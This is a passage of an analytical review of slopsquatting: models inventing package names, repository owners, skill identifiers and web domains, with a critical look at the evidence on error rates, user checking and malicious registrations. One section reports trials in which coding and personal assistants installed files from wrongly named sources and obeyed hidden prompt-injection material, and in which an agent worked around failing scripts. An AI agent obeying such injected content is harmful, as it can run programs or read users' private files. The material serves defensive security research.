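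In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) started instead with addresses that scammers already controlled. They collected 28,570 working pages from two databases of known scams and had models turn the pages' contents into ordinary coding requests. They looked only at web addresses because malicious ones can do immediate damage and existing services can detect them.

Chen and colleagues gave the requests to four models from 2024, without search tools, and counted an address as malicious if any of three detection services flagged it. On average, 4.24% of the code samples contained a malicious address. The team then took the 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven models from 2025, whose rates of malicious code ranged from 12.9% to 47.3%. Those rates apply to requests chosen for their difficulty, and even the 4.24% applies to requests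 modelled on scam pages, not to everyday programming.

The study began with a real loss in November 2024, when a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token on a trading platform that had no official programming interface. ChatGPT's code sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scammer's address. The script didn't work at first, so the user debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds. Within 30 minutes of running the final version, the user had lost about $2,500 from the wallet.

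Whether this is a three-party harm depends on whom the scammers were trying to fool. If they wrote their pages for human readers and a model was later trained on them, the model made an honest mistake. Netcraft believes the campaign behind this address also created fake programmer accounts so that AI training systems would collect them, which would be closer to tampering with the model.

### Repositories and skills

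The highest rates come from tests in which the model had to identify one particular thing. A repository is a project's store of code on a site such as GitHub, and its address includes the project's name and its owner's account name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so when they ask a coding assistant to download the repository, the model has to supply the owner's.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the download command for 15 repositories, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten repositories that had recently become popular, compared with 0.9% for five famous ones created between 2013 and 2018. The models' average error rates for the recent repositories ranged from 72.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for two Gemini models.

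Most of these errors would not have helped an opportunist, because many pointed to accounts that already belonged to someone else and some contained only a placeholder. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, anyone could have claimed the owner's name that the model gave. That is still about five times the rate at which commercial models invent package names, and models from different companies often produced the same unclaimed name.

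Spira and colleagues then tested skills using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with a public skill marketplace. The marketplace shows each skill under a readable title but files it under a separate identifier, and the two may not match. They ran the assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it for each of 14 skills ten times. In 127 of the 140 trials, the assistant chose an identifier that they class as unclaimed. It found the right skill in the other 13.

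The researchers chose the 14 skills from more than 56,000 on the marketplace because their names were of two kinds that had already caused errors, so the 91% does not show how often an average request fails. However, one of the 14 was the marketplace's second most downloaded skill, with 212,000 installations. The assistant never installed the right version of it in 40 trials across four models.

It is also somewhat unclear what the skill trials measured. Spira and colleagues call the identifiers unclaimed, but they explain in their ethics section that they had registered the identifiers themselves and posted harmless copies of the real skills there. An assistant that searched the marketplace could have found the team's copy. If so, some of the 127 results show what happens after an opportunist has claimed a name, and the rate before anyone claims it might be lower.

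The researchers ran only ten trials per condition because they did each one by hand. Ten errors in ten trials are compatible with a true error rate of about 70%. Pooling the trials helps less than it seems to, because we learn little about other skills from repeated requests for one.

### Why new and obscure items fare worst

| Test | What the model had to supply | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
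| Netcraft | A named brand's login address | Distinct domains that were not the brand's | 34% |
| Rao and colleagues | Links to support an answer | Dead links with no archived copy | 3–13% |
| Chen and colleagues | Code for a request based on a scam page | Code samples with a malicious address | 4.24% |
| Spira and colleagues, repositories | The owner of a recent project | Answers with the wrong owner | 92.4% |
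| Spira and colleagues, skills | The identifier of a chosen skill | Trials that ended at an unclaimed name | 91% |

A model that needs a package can usually fall back on one that is well covered in its training data, but it can't substitute a different project when it has to name the owner of a particular one. If that project is missing from its training data, the model can look up the owner, report that it lacks the information, or guess, and a guess will probably be wrong.

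A repository's age affects whether a model gets its owner right. Thousands of pages mention a repository that has been famous for ten years, so its owner's name appears many times in the training data, while a project created after training ended doesn't appear at all. Spira and colleagues found that the only recent repositories a model got right were ones created before its training cutoff. Spracklen and colleagues had found a much weaker effect of the same kind for packages, probably because their questions left the model free to choose an older package.

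Obscurity has a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. Netcraft reports that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global brands, and suggests that training data contain less about them, but it publishes no figures by size. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, which covered 168,021 links from three models, 5.4% of links were dead for business questions and 11.4% for theology. Healthcare was also among the worst fields, although it is not obscure. These figures include real pages that had gone offline, so they may partly reflect how often websites in a field change.

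Models often get obscure items wrong, but few people ask about them, which limits the damage. In the formula for expected loss, the error rate (e) is high but the number of queries (Q) is low. When a new project suddenly becomes popular, both are high. Its popularity is also public, so an opportunist can see the demand. New and popular items are therefore a greater concern than obscure ones, at least until models have learned about them or assistants reliably look them up.

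### What changes with an agent

When a chatbot gives someone a wrong login address, that person still has to open it, and may notice an odd spelling or a page that looks wrong. An agent takes over those steps. For example, a user asks for a code project by its correct name, the model fills in the wrong owner, and the agent downloads that owner's files. The user may see only that the download succeeded.

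Agents can also hide the error message that an unclaimed name would cause. A person who saw it might stop and check the name, but an agent will often try to fix the problem itself. Spira and colleagues saw one agent repair a faulty test script and rerun it until it worked, though they didn't measure how common this was.

The agent then reads the files it has downloaded, and if a stranger wrote them, they can contain a prompt injection. Someone who exploits the mistaken name can therefore make the agent do anything it has permission to do, including running programs and reading private files.

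Spira and colleagues ran the whole chain on their own machines to see how often it would succeed. They kept only harmless copies in public and added the hostile material locally. Six coding assistants did what the hidden material was meant to make them do in 20% to 65% of trials, and three personal assistants did so in 40% to 100%. The 40% came from a setup using GPT-5.4, the only model that fully inspected the skill's code before running it, and it sometimes refused.

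The coding trials all used one repository, for which most of the models gave the same wrong owner, and ran only 20 times per condition. Some assistants acted only after the user asked another innocent question. Because the public copies were harmless, the trials didn't test whether GitHub or the skill marketplace would have caught a malicious one. Several vendors told the researchers that the problem fell outside their security programmes.

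Each skill trial began with a newly installed assistant in its default configuration, with no memory of the user. This fairly represents a new user's experience, but someone who has used an assistant for months may have given it preferences or permissions that change the result. Two of the three personal assistants also couldn't fetch skills from the marketplace until the user had installed an extra program.

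Small changes to a coding assistant could matter even more. In one such product, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong owner every time it was told directly to download the test repository, but never when it was asked for the download command, because in that case it searched the web first. Between January and April 2026, an update to the same product cut another model's error rate on the direct instruction from at least 65% to about 6%. The published rates therefore apply to particular versions, and some will already be out of date.

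A product can give users back the chance to notice a mistake by asking them to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. New users skip the prompts entirely in about 20% of sessions by letting the agent approve everything, according to an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, a technology news site.

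A test of dangerous commands gives more direct evidence. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), according to the software site Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it used them to support replacing many of the prompts with an automatic check. Even so, a download command with the wrong owner's name would probably be harder to spot than an openly dangerous one, because it looks like the command the user wanted.

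## Field evidence on whether people and agents act on the wrong answer

An invented package name harms nobody until someone installs it. In the formula for expected loss, this step is r, the share of users who act on the error. Researchers can't measure r by questioning models alone, so some have published harmless decoy packages under invented names and counted the downloads. Others have observed whether people and agents check a model's output. The downloads suggest that some people and machines do fetch invented names, but the counts are a poor guide to how many. The behavioural studies mostly found little checking.

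### Decoy packages

Bar Lanyado's *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (2023), written for the security company Vulcan Cyber, was an early warning. He asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, popular programming questions. It recommended at least one unpublished package for more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, and for more than 80 of 227 about Python. He also asked for more packages after each question, which probably raised these numbers.

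Lanyado then carried out the remaining steps himself. He published a package under one of the invented names, asked ChatGPT a similar question in a new conversation, and got the same name back. When he installed the package, it sent the computer's name to a server he controlled. This showed that ChatGPT could repeat an invented name, which bears on the error rate, e. But because Lanyado played both the opportunist and the victim, the demonstration doesn't measure r. Vulcan Cyber also had a product to sell, and the post ends by offering readers a demonstration of it.

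After moving to another security company, Lasso Security, Lanyado tested whether anyone would install a package that models wrongly recommended. Models kept telling programmers to install a Python package called huggingface-cli. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool of that name, but the package containing it is called something else. In December 2023 Lanyado published an empty package as huggingface-cli. He also published an empty package under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, he reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a figure of more than 15,000 for roughly the same period and adds that the cause of the downloads is unclear.

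By February 2024, the decoy had also appeared in the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). In one respect this is better evidence than the download count, because scanners download packages but don't write instructions. Somebody at a large company evidently believed the name was right. The formula misses anyone who installed the decoy by following those instructions, because Q counts only queries to a model.

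A person could easily have made the Alibaba mistake that The Register blames on AI, since it is natural to assume that a tool and its package share a name. For *npx Confusion*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, searched documentation and build scripts for commands that named packages nobody had published on npm. He claimed 128 of these names between July 2025 and January 2026, and they drew 121,539 downloads. Three names accounted for 79% of the total, and the busiest drew 48,356. All three belonged to real tools published under a different package name, as with huggingface-cli. A model may have written some of that documentation, but people can make the same mistake without one. Lanyado's count therefore shows that huggingface-cli was an attractive name, but not how many people got it from a model.

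Another of Eriksen's decoys has a firmer link to a model. On 14 January 2026 he claimed the package name react-codeshift, which blends two real tools for updating code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he traces the name to a single upload of 47 model-written agent skills in October 2025. At least two of them contained a command for agents to run the package, which did not exist. By January the command was in 237 repositories, nearly all of them direct copies of the original project. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Because the 237 repositories trace back to one error, their number doesn't measure how often models make it.

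The package received about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen published it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. He reports that a package nobody uses normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards, so he attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but he did not identify who or what made the requests, and they could also have come from a late scanner or a curious programmer. Even if he is right, an opportunist would have reached at most a dozen machines in five days, though that could still do serious harm if one of them held a company's passwords.

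### What a download count includes

Registries count file transfers, so their download figures don't show how many people used a package. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry adds one to a package's count each time it successfully sends out the file, including to mirrors (servers that keep their own copy of the registry), robots that download every package for analysis, and automated build servers. Eriksen's estimate of 60 to 100 automatic downloads applies to each published version, so a decoy with three versions could collect 300 before anyone used it. According to PyPI Stats, which publishes download figures for Python packages, mirrors probably inflate the counts of less common packages in particular.

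Repeat installs can add far more. Many software projects rebuild and test their code after every change, often in a fresh environment where every package has to be downloaded again. A project that does this 40 times a day with the wrong package on its list of required packages would download it 3,600 times in 90 days. Nine such projects would exceed Lanyado's total, although only nine people may have made the mistake. The download count for Lanyado's nonsense package can't be used to correct for this, because no project would have listed that package.

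The count also doesn't show why each download happened. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, another Aikido article, describes a package that was still getting 233 downloads per week after researchers had confirmed it was malicious. Durnas suggests that models may still recommend it, other software may depend on it, or old documentation may mention it.

A decoy's download count is therefore best read as a practical upper bound on the number of people a model has misled, though it can be too low because some installs never reach the registry. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the counts "highly inaccurate" and notes that they are lowered by caches, which keep local copies of files for reuse. When npm was serving about a billion downloads a week, it estimated that 66% of installs came from a cache. A company with an internal mirror might also download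 a decoy once and pass it on to many employees. For a new package, the installs missed this way are probably fewer than the automated downloads, since a computer can't have a cached copy of a package it has never downloaded.

Even an exact count of misled people would not reveal r. By publishing the decoy, the researcher sets c, the chance that someone controls the name, to one and keeps the loss L at zero. The decoy then measures only the number of people misled, which is Q × e × r. A result of 3,000 could mean that 3,000 people saw the wrong name and all of them installed it, or that 300,000 saw it and one in a hundred did. To tell which, the researcher would need the number of people who received the wrong name, which probably only the providers could supply.

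### Whether agents check

An agent could check a package before installing it. Software projects can publish evidence of where their code came from, such as a cryptographic signature or a signed record of how they built it. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether assistants look at this evidence. Shan asked three models to install copies of six research software projects. Some copies had valid evidence, some had a signature from the wrong source, and some had no evidence.

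Assistants opened any of this evidence before deciding whether to install in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and none ever ran a command to verify it. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for all nine, opening the evidence in 2.5% of its trials. The stronger models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6 did no better, opening it once in 194 further trials. Requiring approval for each command didn't help either, but a script approved every request, so the experiment did not test what a careful person would have caught.

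The user had already given Shan's assistants the project, and its name was not an invented one, so they had little reason for suspicion. They also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the publisher. For r, the result suggests that evidence of origin will seldom stop an agent that has already chosen a package, but it doesn't show how often an agent would accept a false name.

The evidence on false names is mixed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a locally run coding model with ten requests, each naming a fabricated package. The model used the fabricated name once, chose a similar name three times, sometimes also invented, and substituted real packages the other six times. Dasu and colleagues, by contrast, found that open models went along with fictional names 94% of the time. Ten requests to one model can't overturn that result, but they show that models don't always comply. *Setup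 Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) adds that agents are much better at catching bad names than bad sources, and that models that install a hostile package unprompted will detect the problem when asked to look.

### Whether people check

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* provides the largest of these records of what people do after seeing an AI answer. In March 2025, 900 American adults let the centre track their browsing. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

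| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows summaries more often for questions and long queries, so the type of search might explain some of the difference. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same panel's data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlling for each query's length and wording and each person's habits. The difference remained, though it was smaller for longer queries. They don't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

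The researchers also had to reconstruct what participants had seen by rerunning the searches in April, when some pages would have changed. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

The click figures are relevant to r but don't estimate it. Many of the summaries were presumably correct, and someone who didn't click may have checked elsewhere or never intended to act on the answer. Clicks are even less informative about phone numbers. A person can dial a number straight from the results page, and if the summary took it from a scammer's page, clicking the source would only show them the same number.

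In an experiment, researchers can control whether the answer is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and not on the answer they were shown. If people behave this way outside the experiment, r averages two very different groups, and an opportunist can rely on the group that never checks.

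The participants who checked rarely used the links the chatbot provided, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This may be because the researchers deliberately wrote questions on which online sources conflict. Participants stood to gain only £0.10 per question, so people with their own money at stake might check more.

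Links can increase trust without anyone opening them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants trusted information less when it was presented as AI-generated, but reference links raised their trust by the same amount whether the links were valid or invented. Those who trusted AI results more also spent less time evaluating them. The questions concerned public policy and health, so the effect on trust in a login address or phone number could differ. If it carries over, citations could raise r without lowering e.

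In a small study, students rarely used references even when their task was to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, yet the students clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%.

People report checking more often than these records suggest. In an April 2026 survey by F-Secure (2026), 29.9% of users said they regularly checked chatbot answers and 35.5% said they rarely or never did, although nine in ten considered checking mostly or entirely their own responsibility. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, cites a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. These surveys asked about chatbots, whereas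 Pew tracked Google searches, so the gap doesn't prove that people exaggerate. Both surveys also come from interested parties, since F-Secure sells security products and the British survey was part of a study for online publishers, who lose visitors when readers don't click.

Professional experience may offer little protection. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) studied 44 professional developers as they wrote security-related code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They knew the researchers would assess security, but only a few explicitly considered it while using Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. Nobody wrote fully secure code without Copilot either, so the study doesn't show that the assistant made them careless. It also tested how they used real security functions, not whether they would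 notice a nonexistent package.

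## Records of who registers the names that models invent

An invented name can do harm only once an opportunist controls it, and the chance of that is c in the formula for expected loss. Researchers can't measure c with decoy packages, because they claim the names themselves, so the evidence has to come from registration records. These show when somebody took a name and sometimes what they did with it. For software packages, strangers claimed about 1% of a large set of invented names within six months, and at least one of them published malware. For web domains, phishers have registered names that models had also produced, but nobody has shown that the phishers got the names from a model or that a model sent them any victims.

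### How many invented package names strangers claimed

In April 2026, Churilov tested five models, which produced 2,282 distinct package names that did not exist at the time. In early November, Churilov checked the live registries and found that somebody had since registered 25 of them (1.1%), 22 on PyPI and three on npm. If these names are typical of what models invent, the share registered over six months is probably between 0.7% and 1.6%.

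One of the 25 packages had carried malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher described it as a name reservation, and a third contained no code. Churilov classified the other 22 from registry records without inspecting their contents. Between one and 23 of the 2,282 invented names therefore had a hostile package after six months, which puts c for an average name between 0.04% and 1%.

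Strangers registered only one of the 104 names that all five models had invented, although opportunists should prefer the names that models repeat most. This may be partly because registries would refuse many of those names, which resemble existing packages or begin with an organisation's prefix. Strangers must therefore have taken more than 1.1% of the names they could claim, though it isn't clear how much more. Cost probably isn't the obstacle, since Churilov spent about $1,160 on model use and registering a package is free.

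Some of the 25 registrations may also be coincidences, so they don't show that 25 people were exploiting models. In July 2026 PyPI had about 857,000 registered names and npm about 4.2 million. Programmers keep adding new ones, often built from ordinary technical words, and some will match a model's invention by chance. To tell coincidence from exploitation, Churilov would have needed a comparison set of equally plausible names that no model had invented. The timing fits coincidence reasonably well. Among the names that Churilov had never published, the median registration came after 89 days, and a steady rate of registration over the whole period would have given a median of about 95.

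Even so, 1% is far below a figure that circulates in the industry. Cloudsmith, which sells package management software, claims that 20–35% of hallucinated package names became malicious uploads in 2023, and attributes the figure to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. At that rate, 456 to 799 of Churilov's names would have become malicious packages, but at most 23 did. The years differ, but it would be odd for the share to have fallen that far while coding assistants were becoming more popular.

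### The accidental leak

Churilov's study also became an unplanned test of whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. On 29 April 2026 Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. The next day Churilov accidentally put the same list in a public code repository. It remained available there, and in an open archive, until 7 November. Early versions of the paper had also included some of the names.

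If opportunists look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov had specified the groups and the main test in the same advance plan as the recount. Doing so prevents a researcher from picking the comparison with the most striking result.

The main test compared published and unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Including all the other names would have made the comparison somewhat unfair, because a name that five models invent is probably more natural than one that a single model invents, and a stranger may be more likely to think of it independently. The test also used only names of similar length that the models had produced about equally often, which left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

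| Group | Names | Registered by November |
|---|---|---|
| All published names | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Published names printed in the paper | 13 | 1 (7.7%) |
| Published names that were only in the leaked list | 91 | 0 |
| All unpublished names | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |
| Main test, published names | 87 | 0 |
| Main test, unpublished names | 101 | 2 (2.0%) |

Strangers registered two fewer of the published names than of the unpublished ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The main test excluded the one published name that somebody registered, because no name in the comparison group was similar enough in length and frequency. That name was among the 13 printed in the paper, but a single registration is too little evidence to conclude that people read papers more than repositories.

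The test could have missed a substantial effect. Churilov calculates that, if about 1% of names would have been registered anyway, the study could reliably detect only an increase to about 10.5% or more. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, there would still have been about a 17% chance of seeing no registrations among the 87 names. If it had tripled the rate, the chance would have been about 7%.

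Churilov also reports a 95% confidence interval that excludes any increase above 2.5 percentage points. The interval gives the range of effects that fit the data the study happened to get, whereas the 10.5% is the effect that a study of this size could reliably detect. The interval's upper limit is low partly because two unpublished names were taken. If none had been taken, the same method would have allowed an increase of up to 4.2 points.

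The leak also gave the list little publicity. The only signs that anybody noticed it are twenty downloads of the archive and one public copy of the repository, and Churilov can't tell who made them. The result is some comfort to researchers who have made a similar mistake, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a list of good targets circulated on a criminal forum.

### Names that somebody had already used

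The count of 25 excludes every name registered before April, because a registry check counts those names as real packages. The 1% therefore leaves out the opportunists who acted fastest.

Churilov checked public malware records for the names that models suggested. When npm removes a malicious package, it can put an empty placeholder under the same name. Thirteen of the suggested npm names led to such placeholders. Ten of the suggested Python names had malware records from before 2026, and their packages were gone. So at least 23 of the names that models recommended in April had hosted malware at some point.

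This is better evidence of danger than the 1%, since it shows models recommending names that criminals had already used. It doesn't show that the criminals chose those names because of a model. They may have been relying on human mistakes, which often produce the same names, or the models may have learned the names from text written while the packages were available. The number is also too high as a measure of today's risk, because a programmer who installs one of the 13 npm names now gets npm's placeholder.

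Names of this kind are easy to overcount. The detection tool in *Names Can Hurt* raised 179 warnings about packages in models' code, and half of them concerned packages already on PyPI. The paper describes these as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but the tool never looked at their code. It relied mainly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to a GitHub page, and by those measures a neglected package can look much like a trap. Of the roughly 90 warnings about existing packages, 36 concerned pil, the name Python programmers use to import Pillow, a genuine image package. The tool translated import names only when PyPI had no package of the same name, so correct code that used Pillow could set off the warning. According to the paper's table, another flagged package belongs to Mozilla.

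### Unit 42's invented domains

The largest study of web domains, published on 30 June 2026, comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 used a program to research 913 brands and write 685,339 prompts about their websites and services. It ran the prompts through two small, cheap models released in April and June 2025, at three temperatures from nearly deterministic to very random, and collected 2.1 million distinct web addresses.

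Of those addresses, 809,455 (37%) led nowhere. Threat databases flagged 13,229 (0.6%) as malicious, mostly for spreading malware and about a sixth for phishing. Another 41,313 (1.9%) were parked, adult or too empty to judge.

These figures don't measure the odds a user faces, because Unit 42 designed its prompts to provoke errors and, like Netcraft, counted each distinct address once. The most random setting also raised the share of dead addresses to 43%, compared with 33–35% at the other two settings. The 13,229 malicious addresses are still the most worrying part of the data, because somebody hostile already controlled them, so c was 1. But Unit 42 doesn't say how many were traps imitating a brand and how many were hacked pages on legitimate sites.

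#### Do the figures for free domains add up?

Unit 42's summary highlights about 250,000 invented domains that anyone could still register, but that number is hard to reconcile with another in the same report.

A stranger can register only the root of a web address. In shop.example.org/login, the root is example.org, "shop" is a subdomain, and "login" is a path. Unit 42 reports that the model had invented the root in 10.8% of the dead addresses, or about 87,630. In the other 89.2%, it had invented a subdomain or a path on a domain that already existed. Each address has exactly one root, so the dead addresses can contain at most 87,630 unregistered roots, and fewer if several addresses share a root. That is far below the 250,000 that Unit 42 says came from the same addresses.

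A likely explanation is that Unit 42 sorted the addresses by whether they had a subdomain, not by whether anyone had registered the root domain. In one of its cases, the models invented an "admin" subdomain of a domain that didn't exist either. This method would count that address as a subdomain, even though its root was available to register. If Unit 42 sorted all the addresses this way, the 250,000 could be correct, but the 10.8% would mean something different from what the report says.

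The figures for paths support the same conclusion. Unit 42 describes half of the dead addresses as invented paths on real, registered domains, but it identified dead addresses by looking up the server behind each domain. That lookup ignores the path, so an invented page on a working site should not have been counted as dead. Depending on which statement is wrong, the number of domains available to register is either about 250,000 or below 88,000. Neither figure shows how many of these domains a model would give in response to an ordinary question.

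### Did the phishers get their names from a model?

Unit 42 put the free domains on a watchlist and waited for somebody to register them. It describes six cases.

| Brand | When somebody registered the domain | What Unit 42 reports |
|---|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after a model produced it | A phishing site that collected card and bank details |
| A national postal service | 51 days after | A copy of the brand's site that offered a malicious Android app |
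| A sports betting company | 45 days after | A fake site that collected logins |
| A rival betting company | 40 days after | A similar site by the same person or group |
| A regional European bank | 35 days after | A new registration of an old domain, with no attack described |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | A page that collected staff logins |

The report's summary gives the range as 18 to 51 days, but none of these cases has a gap of 18.

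Unit 42 concludes from these cases that attackers register invented domains to catch people whom models send there. The cases show that models and phishers produce the same names, but not that either got them from the other. A simpler explanation is that phishers thought of the names independently, since the domains combine a brand's name with an ordinary word such as "login", "app" or "business".

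Phishers were registering domains that imitate brands on a large scale before chatbots were common. SiliconANGLE's *Report finds cybersquatting is on the rise and targeting major brands* (2020) describes an earlier count by Unit 42, which found 13,857 new domains imitating well-known brands in a single month, about 450 a day. At that pace, phishers and other squatters would register around 23,000 in 51 days. A watchlist of tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible brand domains would probably match a few of them by chance. Some phishers don't choose their names individually. GBHackers, a security news site, reports on a scam text campaign whose domains followed set patterns, such as a word about paying tolls followed by arbitrary characters.

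The case of the Emirati bank supports the simpler explanation. Somebody registered that domain on 1 April 2025 and used it for phishing for nearly a year before Unit 42's models produced it. Unit 42 presents this as proof that models predictably invent the same names, and writes that humans and models "independently converged" on the domain. But if one phisher could think of this name independently, the phishers in the other five cases could have thought of theirs independently too. The European bank's domain also had an earlier owner, so someone had already thought of that name.

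The Emirati domain is at least as old as either model. This weakens another of Unit 42's arguments, that the models can't have learned the malicious domains in training because both models came out before anyone registered the domains. The models may well not have seen the Emirati domain, since companies usually collect training data months before a release, but the release dates don't establish this.

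The gaps of 23 to 51 days don't measure how quickly phishers react to models. Each gap runs from the day Unit 42 first got the name from a model to the day somebody registered it, so its length depends on when Unit 42 ran its prompts. If Unit 42 had run them three months earlier and got the same answers, every gap would have been three months longer. The order of events is also no evidence of cause, because a domain on a list of unregistered domains can only be registered after the list is made.

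In the postal marketplace case, Unit 42 recovered the phishing site's files and found logs of a coding assistant copying the real storefront and writing the server code. Unit 42 infers that the phisher also used a model's prediction to find the domain, but the logs it describes cover how the site was built, not how its name was chosen. Even if the assistant did suggest the name, it would have been giving a criminal what he asked for, and the victims might still have reached the site through text messages or emails.

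Unit 42 names no victim who reached any of the six sites through a model. In the marketplace case, such a route looks unlikely, because the published prompts were for things like an administrator's dashboard or a test system for payments, whereas the phishing site was aimed at customers. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026) nevertheless records the practice as "resulting in credential theft and other harms". It is a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. People who use such monitors to count incidents would be including harm that was inferred rather than documented.

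A comparison set could test the claim that models influence phishers. Unit 42 could list equally plausible brand domains that its models never produced, and track them alongside the invented ones over the same months. If phishers registered the invented names at five times the rate of the others, a model would be a likely source. If the rates were about equal, the models would just be predicting names that phishers come up with on their own. Unit 42 doesn't report how many domains on its watchlist were registered by anyone, so even the rate for the invented names is unknown.

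Showing harm, on the other hand, doesn't require knowing how the phisher chose the name. A user who follows a model's wrong answer to a fake bank site is in the same danger whether or not the phisher knows about hallucinations. It does require evidence that the model gives the address in response to ordinary questions. Ideally, there would also be a record from the fake site showing that visitors came from a chatbot.

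### PhantomRaven and unused-imports

The evidence for the best-known example of slopsquatting by an apparent criminal has the same gap. In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and called the campaign PhantomRaven. The packages looked empty, but installing one fetched code from a server outside npm, and that code collected information about the programmer's machine. Koi sells protection against such packages, and Unit 42 now lists Koi's product among those that protect Palo Alto Networks' customers.

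Koi supported the figure of 126 by publishing the full list of names, but the count later proved too low. Misal and Raj (2026) report in *The Return of PhantomRaven* that another company, Sonatype, found 83 more packages from the same period. Misal and Raj also identified a further 88 that appeared between November 2025 and February 2026.

The 86,000 downloads average about 680 per package, but they don't represent 86,000 victims. Aikido reports 60 to 100 automatic downloads per version, so scanners alone would account for at least 7,600 to 12,600 of them.

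There is also some doubt about whether the person behind the campaign was a criminal. Koi wrote that the packages were "actively stealing" access tokens and other secrets. Misal and Raj, of the security company Endor Labs, compared code from all four waves of the campaign and found it nearly identical. The code gathered email addresses, details of the machine and signs of which build systems the victim used, but they found no indication that it had taken any secrets.

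In March 2026 the packages' author told Misal and Raj that there was no malicious intent and that the data was meant to prove to companies that they were vulnerable, possibly in return for bug bounties. Misal and Raj softened their wording but still objected that the author had used more than 50 disposable accounts, collected more than a demonstration needs, and left no notice that the packages were research. Misal and Raj mention no bounty rules or prior agreements like those that covered Birsan's experiment.

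Koi's evidence for a link to AI is the packages' names. The package unused-imports, for example, resembles eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real add-on for a tool that checks JavaScript code. Koi writes that an assistant "might suggest" the shorter name, and that PhantomRaven created packages under names that models had invented. But it describes no test in which a model recommended any of the 126 packages. Koi also says that some victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but doesn't explain how it knows this.

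Misal and Raj also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they describe some of its names as a bet that developers will leave out the prefix when typing a package's name, which is a human error. Many of the other names on Koi's list look like companies' internal packages, including several built around GitLab and Airbnb. Those names would suit dependency confusion, which doesn't need a model and is still in use. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) found npm packages that imitated real companies' internal package names. PhantomRaven's author may have had all these mistakes in mind, or may have tried any name that looked useful and was available.

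OSV (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists version 9.9.0 of unused-imports as malware and cites Koi's report. Public records don't show why anyone installed the package. Durnas, who reported the figure of 233 weekly downloads in early February 2026 in an article for Aikido, considers the name consistent with slopsquatting but concedes that Aikido can't prove what the attackers intended. npm has since placed a security hold on the name. If the hold was already in place in February, those 233 downloads were of npm's harmless placeholder.

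These reservations tend to disappear when others repeat the story. *Slopsquatting Attacks*, from another security vendor, Xygeni, states as fact that unused-imports was a hallucinated name, and treats the downloads as a sign of how long such an attack can keep finding victims. The label is also applied to campaigns with even less evidence for it. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses the term in its title, but acknowledges that the names may be randomly generated typosquats and reports no test of whether a model produces them.

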